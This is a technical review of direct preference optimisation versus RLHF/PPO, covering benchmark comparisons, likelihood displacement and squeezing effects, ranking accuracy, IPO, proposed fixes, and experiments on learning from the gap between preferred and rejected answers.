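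Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. This seems too strong, because they acknowledge that when it isn't, RLHF's best policy also prefers the rejected answer. Their argument does show that DPO trains a policy to improve on the reference, and that even a large improvement on a bad reference may not be enough to make the policy prefer the better answer. They propose adding a constraint to enforce that preference.

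### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews so that the reviews were positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. They made 22 training runs across several methods, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and various divergence targets for PPO, and tested each model every 100 steps.

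DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this suggests that PPO optimised it poorly, at least in the implementations tested.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and an existing set of human preferences. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. PPO's performance fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's was steadier. The researchers had barely tuned β.

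People also compared the two models' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 judgements, the margin of error is about six points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told that a summary should be concise, but 47% when asked only which summary covered the important points better.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to other texts by having the DPO and PPO models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. DPO's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

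The third task used the Anthropic dialogues. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen answers in the dataset, and it did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment gave no useful comparison with PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model.

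These results showed that DPO worked, but the largest model had only 6 billion parameters and most of the scores came from GPT-4. In the human study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but it could still make basic mistakes. In one published example, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2. It correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The answer in the dataset was 11, which GPT-4 preferred and called accurate.

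### Comparisons with well-tuned PPO

PPO has many more settings than DPO, so an early comparison could easily have underestimated PPO. Xu and colleagues showed how much these settings matter using a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems. They scored the model by the share of introductory problems it solved with at least one of five programs.

| Training | Problems solved |
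|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With feedback rescaled to a standard range | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a reference that slowly follows the policy as well | 44.4% |

PPO with poor settings made the model much worse than SFT alone. On dialogue, the same changes in settings had little effect on the reward. Weak tuning therefore may not explain all of DPO's early lead, especially since Rafailov and colleagues used large batches and rescaled rewards for PPO in the film review task.

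Xu and colleagues used the tuned version to train Llama-2-7B on the Anthropic dialogues. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties in the remaining 28%. On CodeContests, a harder programming test, PPO raised the share of solved problems from 15.2% after SFT to 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. But the comparison was uneven, because PPO received test results for the model's own programs, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. The zero score also suggests that the DPO run had broken the model, so it is weak evidence of how DPO performs when training goes well.

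A fairer test comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started with a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and trained it with each method on the same five preference datasets. PPO had a higher average over 11 benchmarks on all five, but the mean advantage was only 0.7 points:

| Ability | PPO's average advantage over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
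| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The coding gain appeared with every dataset. Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset of votes by Chatbot Arena users, which made both models less safe, especially the DPO model. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model.

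Because PPO uses a separate reward model, developers can enlarge that model or train on prompts that have no preference labels. DPO has no direct way to do either. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, PPO's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%. With prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, the best model reached 62%, up from 46% after SFT.

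### Why methods with the same optimum give different results

In theory, DPO and RLHF share a best policy, but only if the models can represent the true reward and the ideal policy, and there is enough data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. This could be common, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. If the policy model is flexible enough but the reward model is too simple, DPO has the advantage. InstructGPT might be an example, since its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy model.

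DPO may also need more data than training a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d possible features of an answer, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained to select a small set of features has an error of roughly k log d / n. With 10,000 features and 10 relevant ones, the reward model would need about a hundred times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. But ordinary RLHF doesn't train the reward model to select features this way, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

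Xu and colleagues describe another way DPO and RLHF can differ. A policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving an answer that isn't in the dataset most of the time. In their example, the reference model never gives that answer, so RLHF can't produce the same policy.

Zeng and colleagues repeat this example in 2026 as evidence that the methods aren't equivalent. But the proof requires a reference probability of exactly zero, and language models give nearly every text some probability. If the outside answer were just rare, a reward model could overrate it too, and RLHF might then make it common. In practice, the methods differ because PPO samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for answers in its pairs. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability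 of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data, while PPO kept such answers rare.

The newer measurements don't show a consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing. SmolLM-3B scored 4.84 before either method, 4.70 after DPO and 4.94 after PPO. Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.45 after DPO and 6.23 after PPO, and a third model scored 7.39 and 7.37. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model, citing the head-to-head win rates that Xu and colleagues published in 2024.

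Tuned PPO probably has a modest advantage over DPO on fixed data, mainly in coding and reasoning, but it needs considerably more compute. The reason for the advantage is harder to identify. Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same labelled pairs, but PPO also trained on new answers from the policy, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of a reward model from that of fresh samples.

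## What happens to the probabilities during training

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer had a log-ratio of +5 and the rejected one −15. The difference is 20, which gives a loss of 0.127 at β = 0.1. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 also differ by 20, so they give the same loss and gradient weight. But the chosen answer is then about 1/150 as likely as before training, instead of about 150 times as likely.

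In 2024, several research groups reported that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must gain whatever these two lose.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

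Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, to training on many pairs or long answers, or to the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the simplest possible case, a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times. These are some of their averages:

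| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token, start → lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
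| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was benign because the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which counts as a different token. When they had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same happened in base models without SFT.

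### Why similar answers make it worse

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden vector. For one-token answers, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Each token's score then changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with that difference.

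Suppose that token vectors have just two numbers, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how mild it is:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (1, 1). "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen. But the subtraction cancels most of the negative meaning the two words share, and the remainder points towards "Yes". If training could change each token's score separately, only the scores of "No" and "Never" would change, and "No" would become more likely.

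Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a condition for answers of any length. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in proportion to g_c − g_r, so for a small step the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g_c · (g_c − g_r) = ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

The chosen answer's log-probability falls if g_c · g_r is greater than ‖g_c‖². This requires the chosen and rejected answers' gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly before it fell.

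Jian and colleagues also state that whenever the chosen answer's probability falls, the rejected answer's falls by more. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. When OLMo's probability of the chosen answer, "No", fell by 0.84, its probability of the rejected answer, "Never", could not have fallen as far because it started at 0.15 or less.

Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of longer answers with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses H_c, the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the chosen answer, and H_r, the same sum for the rejected answer:

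CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

This resembles the condition above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a high score predicts displacement. To test this prediction, the researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups.

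Pal and colleagues, who introduced a variant called DPO-Positive in 2024, had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one text into the other. Edit distance did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' test, but it may still matter in datasets of near-identical pairs, such as a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit.

Answer length also affects the CHES score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors of different answers were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer tend to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one.

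SFT on the chosen answers can also make a later fall in their probability more likely, because it leaves them less room to rise. If the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference policy, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier paper that uses such an argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. That conclusion is too strong, since chosen answers became more likely in the low-CHES groups.

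### Where the probability goes

Training against a rejected answer is an SFT step in reverse. It lowers the rejected token's score and raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the result the squeezing effect.

Here is one large step against token D, first when D is unlikely and then when it is likely:

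| Token | Before | After | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 20% | 37% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 1% | 1.3% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.04% | 70% | 48% |

When D starts at 1%, it can lose at most one percentage point, yet A gains 17, nearly all from B and C. When D starts at 70%, every other token gains. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as answers written by other models often are. In DPO, squeezing arises after the two answers diverge, because before that point the chosen and rejected answers' effects on other tokens' scores cancel.

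Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. For 500 prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. During SFT, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, although the probability of rephrased chosen answers fell more slowly than that of rephrased rejected ones.

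Some of the missing probability went to the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the model may start repeating phrases as it concentrates on them. However, many DPO recipes use only one pass.

Jian and colleagues saw something similar with whole answers to "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from a small Qwen model and ran DPO using five correct answers as the chosen responses and five wrong ones as the rejected responses. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not one of the preferred answers. Training made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but it also made the omitted answer more likely.

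Squeezing raises the probability of answers the model already favoured, which fits the view that preference optimisation only redistributes probability. It also reduces the variety of the model's answers, and it can make a bad answer more likely if the model favoured that answer before training.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They tried to use DPO to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label.

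After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers had been refusals, similar to a pair of "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

Before training, both models gave harmful answers to about a fifth to a quarter of the prompts. DPO made these answers more common, even though it never rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal.

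Displacement occurred in this experiment even though the models generated the pairs themselves, which should have limited squeezing. Sampling from the model therefore doesn't prevent displacement if the two answers are too similar. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Refusals are unusual because the main alternative to refusing is the behaviour that training is meant to prevent.

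### An answer that no pair contains

In the example that Zeng and colleagues take from Xu and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the only preference pair marks y₁ as chosen and y₂ as rejected:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | α | 0 | 1 − α |
| The RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When y₂ has zero probability, the margin is infinite and the loss is zero for any positive α. If α is 0.1, the model generates y₃ 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also include α = 0 in their range, but that must be a slip, since y₁ would then have zero probability too and the margin would be undefined.

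A similar problem exists when every probability is positive. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.495 to y₁, 0.495 to y₂ and 0.01 to y₃. At β = 0.1, a policy that assigns 0.1 to y₁, 10⁻¹⁰ to y₂ and almost 0.9 to y₃ has a DPO loss of 0.12. A policy that assigns almost 1 to y₁ and 10⁻⁹ to y₂ has the same loss, because both policies make y₁ a billion times as likely as y₂.

The example shows an outcome the loss allows, but training may not produce it. If each answer had its own adjustable score, training would raise y₁'s score, lower y₂'s and leave y₃'s unchanged, so y₁ would end up with nearly all the probability. In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so y₃'s probability can rise along with y₁'s or instead of it. Whether it does depends on the network and the starting probabilities, and can't be predicted from the pair alone.

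### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

During DPO training, developers usually monitor reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. A pair counts as correct if the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one is higher under the policy than under the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher likelihood. The two measures can differ greatly, as the SimPO paper also reports.

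Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of four released models, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama 2 Chat. The models scored 40% to 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation pairs, or 53% to 54% with an adjustment for answer length. They calculated that perfectly optimised policies would typically reach 93% to 99% without the length adjustment. That comparison is harsh because it assumes training on accurate preferences for these same pairs.

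A fairer test comes from an experiment that ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's dialogue data, then checked how the models ranked the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, and the margins between preferred and rejected responses grew. But when the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

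The reason is that the loss only measures improvement on the reference. Suppose the reference gives the rejected answer a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one's. To make the two answers equally likely, the policy must raise the chosen answer by 30 log units relative to the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss is

− log σ(3) ≈ 0.049

The order flips only when the loss falls below this value. By then the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047, so the pair has little influence on training long before its order is correct. For a gap of 10 log units, the loss only has to fall below 0.31.

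Log-probability gaps of 30 are easy to produce. If the chosen answer has 60 more tokens than the rejected one, with an average probability of about 0.6 each, those extra tokens account for the whole gap. A model that still gives the rejected answer in such a pair a higher probability after training isn't always wrong, because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective does the same unless more than 95% of annotators prefer the chosen answer.

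Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their tests with Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of the two texts in a training pair, but users see new samples from the model, which are very unlikely to include either text.

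### Certain labels and IPO

With a single label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The push to widen the margin therefore weakens but never stops. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the policy therefore overfits however strong the KL penalty is.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite target instead. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Let h be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The loss is

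L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's target for h is 5 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. The log-ratios of +5 and −15 in the earlier example give h = 20, so at β = 0.1 an IPO step would reduce h, whereas a DPO step would still increase it. If 73% of a large group of annotators chose one answer, the average loss at β = 0.1 would be lowest at h = 2.3 for IPO and h = 10 for DPO.

However, IPO may stop too early. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 30 log units, reaching the target at β = 0.1 still leaves that answer ahead by 25. Reversing the order would take a β below about 0.017.

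IPO also controls only a difference, so it doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they repeated the one-token experiments with IPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample for IPO with three answers, only two of which the reference covers. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third.

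### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

L = L_DPO + λ · L_SFT(y_c)

In the worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability starts at −60. One policy raises it to −55, a log-ratio of +5, and another lowers it to −65, a log-ratio of −5. The DPO loss is the same for both, but the SFT loss is 55 for the first and 65 for the second, so the total loss is now lower for the first. Even with λ at only 0.03, the two totals differ by 0.3, which is more than the whole DPO loss of 0.127. A large λ turns training into imitation of the chosen answers, some of which are only the better of two poor ones. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty only when the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does.

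In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. Getting the full benefit therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs, though this dataset had unusually many pairs with similar responses.

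Jian and colleagues combine an SFT objective with a penalty that applies when the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. Their condition implies that a small step on a pair can't lower the chosen answer's probability if the chosen answer's gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. Training on this penalty takes extra computation because it requires differentiating through gradients.

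Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned on chosen answers only. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, its win rate with Claude as judge fell to 54%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

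HyPO, introduced in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changes the reference term. It keeps the DPO loss when the reference ranks a pair correctly, but treats the reference as neutral when it favours the rejected answer. For the pair with a gap of 30 log units, the gradient weight starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5 and stays above 0.5 until the model being trained favours the chosen answer.

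On UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4%, and a judge model preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time. Yuan and colleagues report larger gains for a version that also uses a stronger reference and an extra margin. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four AlpacaEval win rates, and the change to the reference term alone accounted for about half of that gain. A stronger reference isn't enough by itself, since even one trained with SimPO misranked about 45% of the pairs.

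HyPO takes almost no extra training time, but it removes the pull towards the reference model on the pairs where that model and the label disagree. If the label is wrong, HyPO trains harder on the wrong label than DPO does. This could matter a good deal, since annotators often disagree.

Some recent methods target squeezing directly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives, which are rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but training can still push the rejected answer's probability down too strongly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to soften that push. This also slows the removal of answers that really are bad.

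*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the optimiser takes each step. The paper analyses the error, which is the difference between the model's token probabilities and the label, in directions with different curvature λ (how quickly the gradient changes). A step against a rejected answer multiplies the error in each direction by about 1 + aλ, where a depends on the step size, so errors grow fastest where the curvature is highest. This uneven growth produces the squeezing.

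Sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient at slightly shifted parameters. With the right shift, the factor becomes 1 + a(λ − bλ²), where b depends on the size of the shift, so growth slows most in the high-curvature directions. A shift with the opposite sign made squeezing worse in a toy model. Shifting all the parameters would nearly double the computation needed for training, but Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds almost none. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the chosen answers became more likely and the probabilities of the model's most confident answers stopped growing. They also report better benchmark results with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

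## What comparisons add that example answers do not

Training against rejected answers can make the chosen answers less likely and concentrate probability on outputs the model already favoured. Preference optimisation is worth these risks only if the model learns something from rejected answers that it wouldn't learn from SFT on the chosen ones.

The usual argument is that SFT raises the probability of an answer without indicating which alternatives to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, tested this by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both rose, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

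Hong and colleagues say SFT makes rejected answers more likely because its loss has no penalty for them. The loss does lower the score of every token other than the one in the example at each position. But a rejected answer to the same prompt usually shares the chosen answer's topic, tone and format, and training on the chosen answer makes these more likely through the network's shared parameters. A DPO step subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's, so much of what the two answers have in common cancels and the difference remains.

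### Mode-covering and mode-seeking training

SFT and preference training can also move probability at different speeds. Let p be the model's current distribution over answers and q the distribution it should reach. SFT on answers drawn from q minimises the forward divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is large if p gives very little probability to an answer that is common under q. Researchers call this mode-covering because the model has to cover every peak, or mode, of q. The RLHF objective minimises the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), where q is the best policy. This divergence is large if p often produces answers that are rare under q, but a missing good answer increases it much less. Researchers call this mode-seeking.

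Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compare the two for a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the score of answer y by

forward: η · [ q(y) − p(y) ]

reverse: η · p(y) · [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

Here is one step with η = 1 for a prompt with two good answers and a bad one:

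| Answer | Current | Target | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, already common | 30% | 49% | 49% | 69% |
| Good, but rare | 2% | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Bad | 68% | 2% | 47% | 28% |

The reverse step removes more of the bad answer's probability and moves nearly all of it to the good answer that was already common. The forward step raises the rare good answer's probability more. With enough steps, both would reach the target, but developers usually stop training well before that.

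Mode-seeking training can be slower. If the only good answer had a current probability of 2% and a target of 98%, a forward step would raise its score by 0.96 and a reverse (mode-seeking) step by only 0.15. The reverse step is smaller because it is proportional to the answer's current probability.

Although DPO doesn't minimise the reverse divergence, Tajwar and colleagues argue that it is mode-seeking too, because the probability it takes from rejected answers goes disproportionately to the answers that are already most likely. This is essentially the squeezing effect, so DPO's speed and its tendency to reduce variety have the same cause.

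SFT and DPO also have different targets. With unlimited training, SFT on the chosen answers reproduces their distribution, π_c. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the corresponding result for DPO, assuming that each pair combines independent draws from π_c and from a distribution of rejected answers, π_r:

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_c(y) / π_r(y) ]^(1/β)

Suppose that the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and that A makes up 73% of the chosen answers and 27% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers would give A 73% of the time. DPO would give it 88% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. DPO can therefore give an answer more often than it appears among the chosen answers, whereas SFT at its optimum only matches that frequency. Pan and colleagues point out that the two methods have the same optimum if β is 1 and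 the rejected answers come from the reference policy, because π_ref and π_r then cancel, leaving π_c. With the same source of rejected answers but β = 0.1, DPO would still give A almost every time.

### Experiments on negative gradients

Tajwar and colleagues use the term "negative gradient" for any update that explicitly lowers the probability of some answers. DPO, IPO and PPO all have one, while SFT on chosen answers doesn't. The researchers compared such methods in three settings of increasing realism.

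One experiment used a toy problem in which a prompt was one token from a vocabulary of 100 and an answer was ten tokens. The researchers knew the reward exactly and placed its peak either among answers the reference policy rarely gave or among its most common ones. They trained some models on only the best of several sampled answers and others with IPO. IPO found better policies, especially when the highest-reward answers were rare. Most of the gap closed when the researchers added a term to best-of-several training that lowered the probability of rejected answers, which suggests that this lowering was responsible for most of IPO's advantage. In a simpler version with one-token answers, best-of-several training did better than IPO when the highest-reward answers were already common.

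Next, they trained language models with artificial rewards based on answer length. When the reward favoured the shortest answers, which the reference policy rarely wrote, models trained with DPO clearly beat models trained with SFT on the chosen answers. When it favoured answers of average length, the two methods performed about equally well.

Finally, Tajwar and colleagues used realistic preference data with two models, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. DPO improved on the reference policy much more than SFT on the chosen answers did, according to a separate reward model used in place of human judges. SFT raised the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers. DPO lowered both with Pythia, but with Mistral it raised the probabilities of the chosen answers and lowered those of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the Mistral data caused less displacement because its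 pairs often came from models of different ability and so differed more in meaning.

The experiments also covered on-policy sampling, or training on fresh answers from the current model. PPO reached short answers faster with small, frequently collected batches than with large batches that became out of date. For average-length answers, the batch size barely mattered. DPO on fresh pairs beat both ordinary DPO and PPO when the best answers were rare, so fresh samples and negative gradients seem to help in different ways.

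### The same answers with and without their rejected partners

A direct way to test whether comparisons add anything to example answers is to give SFT and DPO the same prompts and chosen answers. The original DPO experiments did this for Reddit summaries. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the SFT model, but DPO from the same starting point did. The summaries in the pairs came from a similar SFT model, so the chosen ones were probably only a little better than what the model already wrote, leaving little to gain from imitating them.

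Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took this further by using chosen answers worse than the model's own. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on what remained. These are average scores on eight benchmarks, including knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
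|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as expected when a model imitates weaker ones, while DPO with the same chosen answers made both slightly better. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when neither is as good as the model's own.

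They tested this explanation by training the 3-billion-parameter model on answers with different numbers of bold headings:

| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, whereas DPO kept increasing the number far beyond that in either answer, until nearly every word was a heading. The comparison gave the direction of change but no stopping point, which is useful for a quality that has no natural limit and harmful for most matters of style.

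In a less artificial test, DPO trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preference reversed instead lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, but no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write.

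The gains were much larger when Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only been through SFT. They ran DPO with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected, which raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

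However, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is stronger than the Tülu model at competition mathematics. It scored 63.1 on a benchmark where the Tülu model started at 31.2, so some of the improvement there may have come from imitating a stronger model. Pairs written by the Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters provide better evidence for delta learning. The larger of the two scored 66.2 on grade-school mathematics, below the Tülu model's 76.0, yet DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8.

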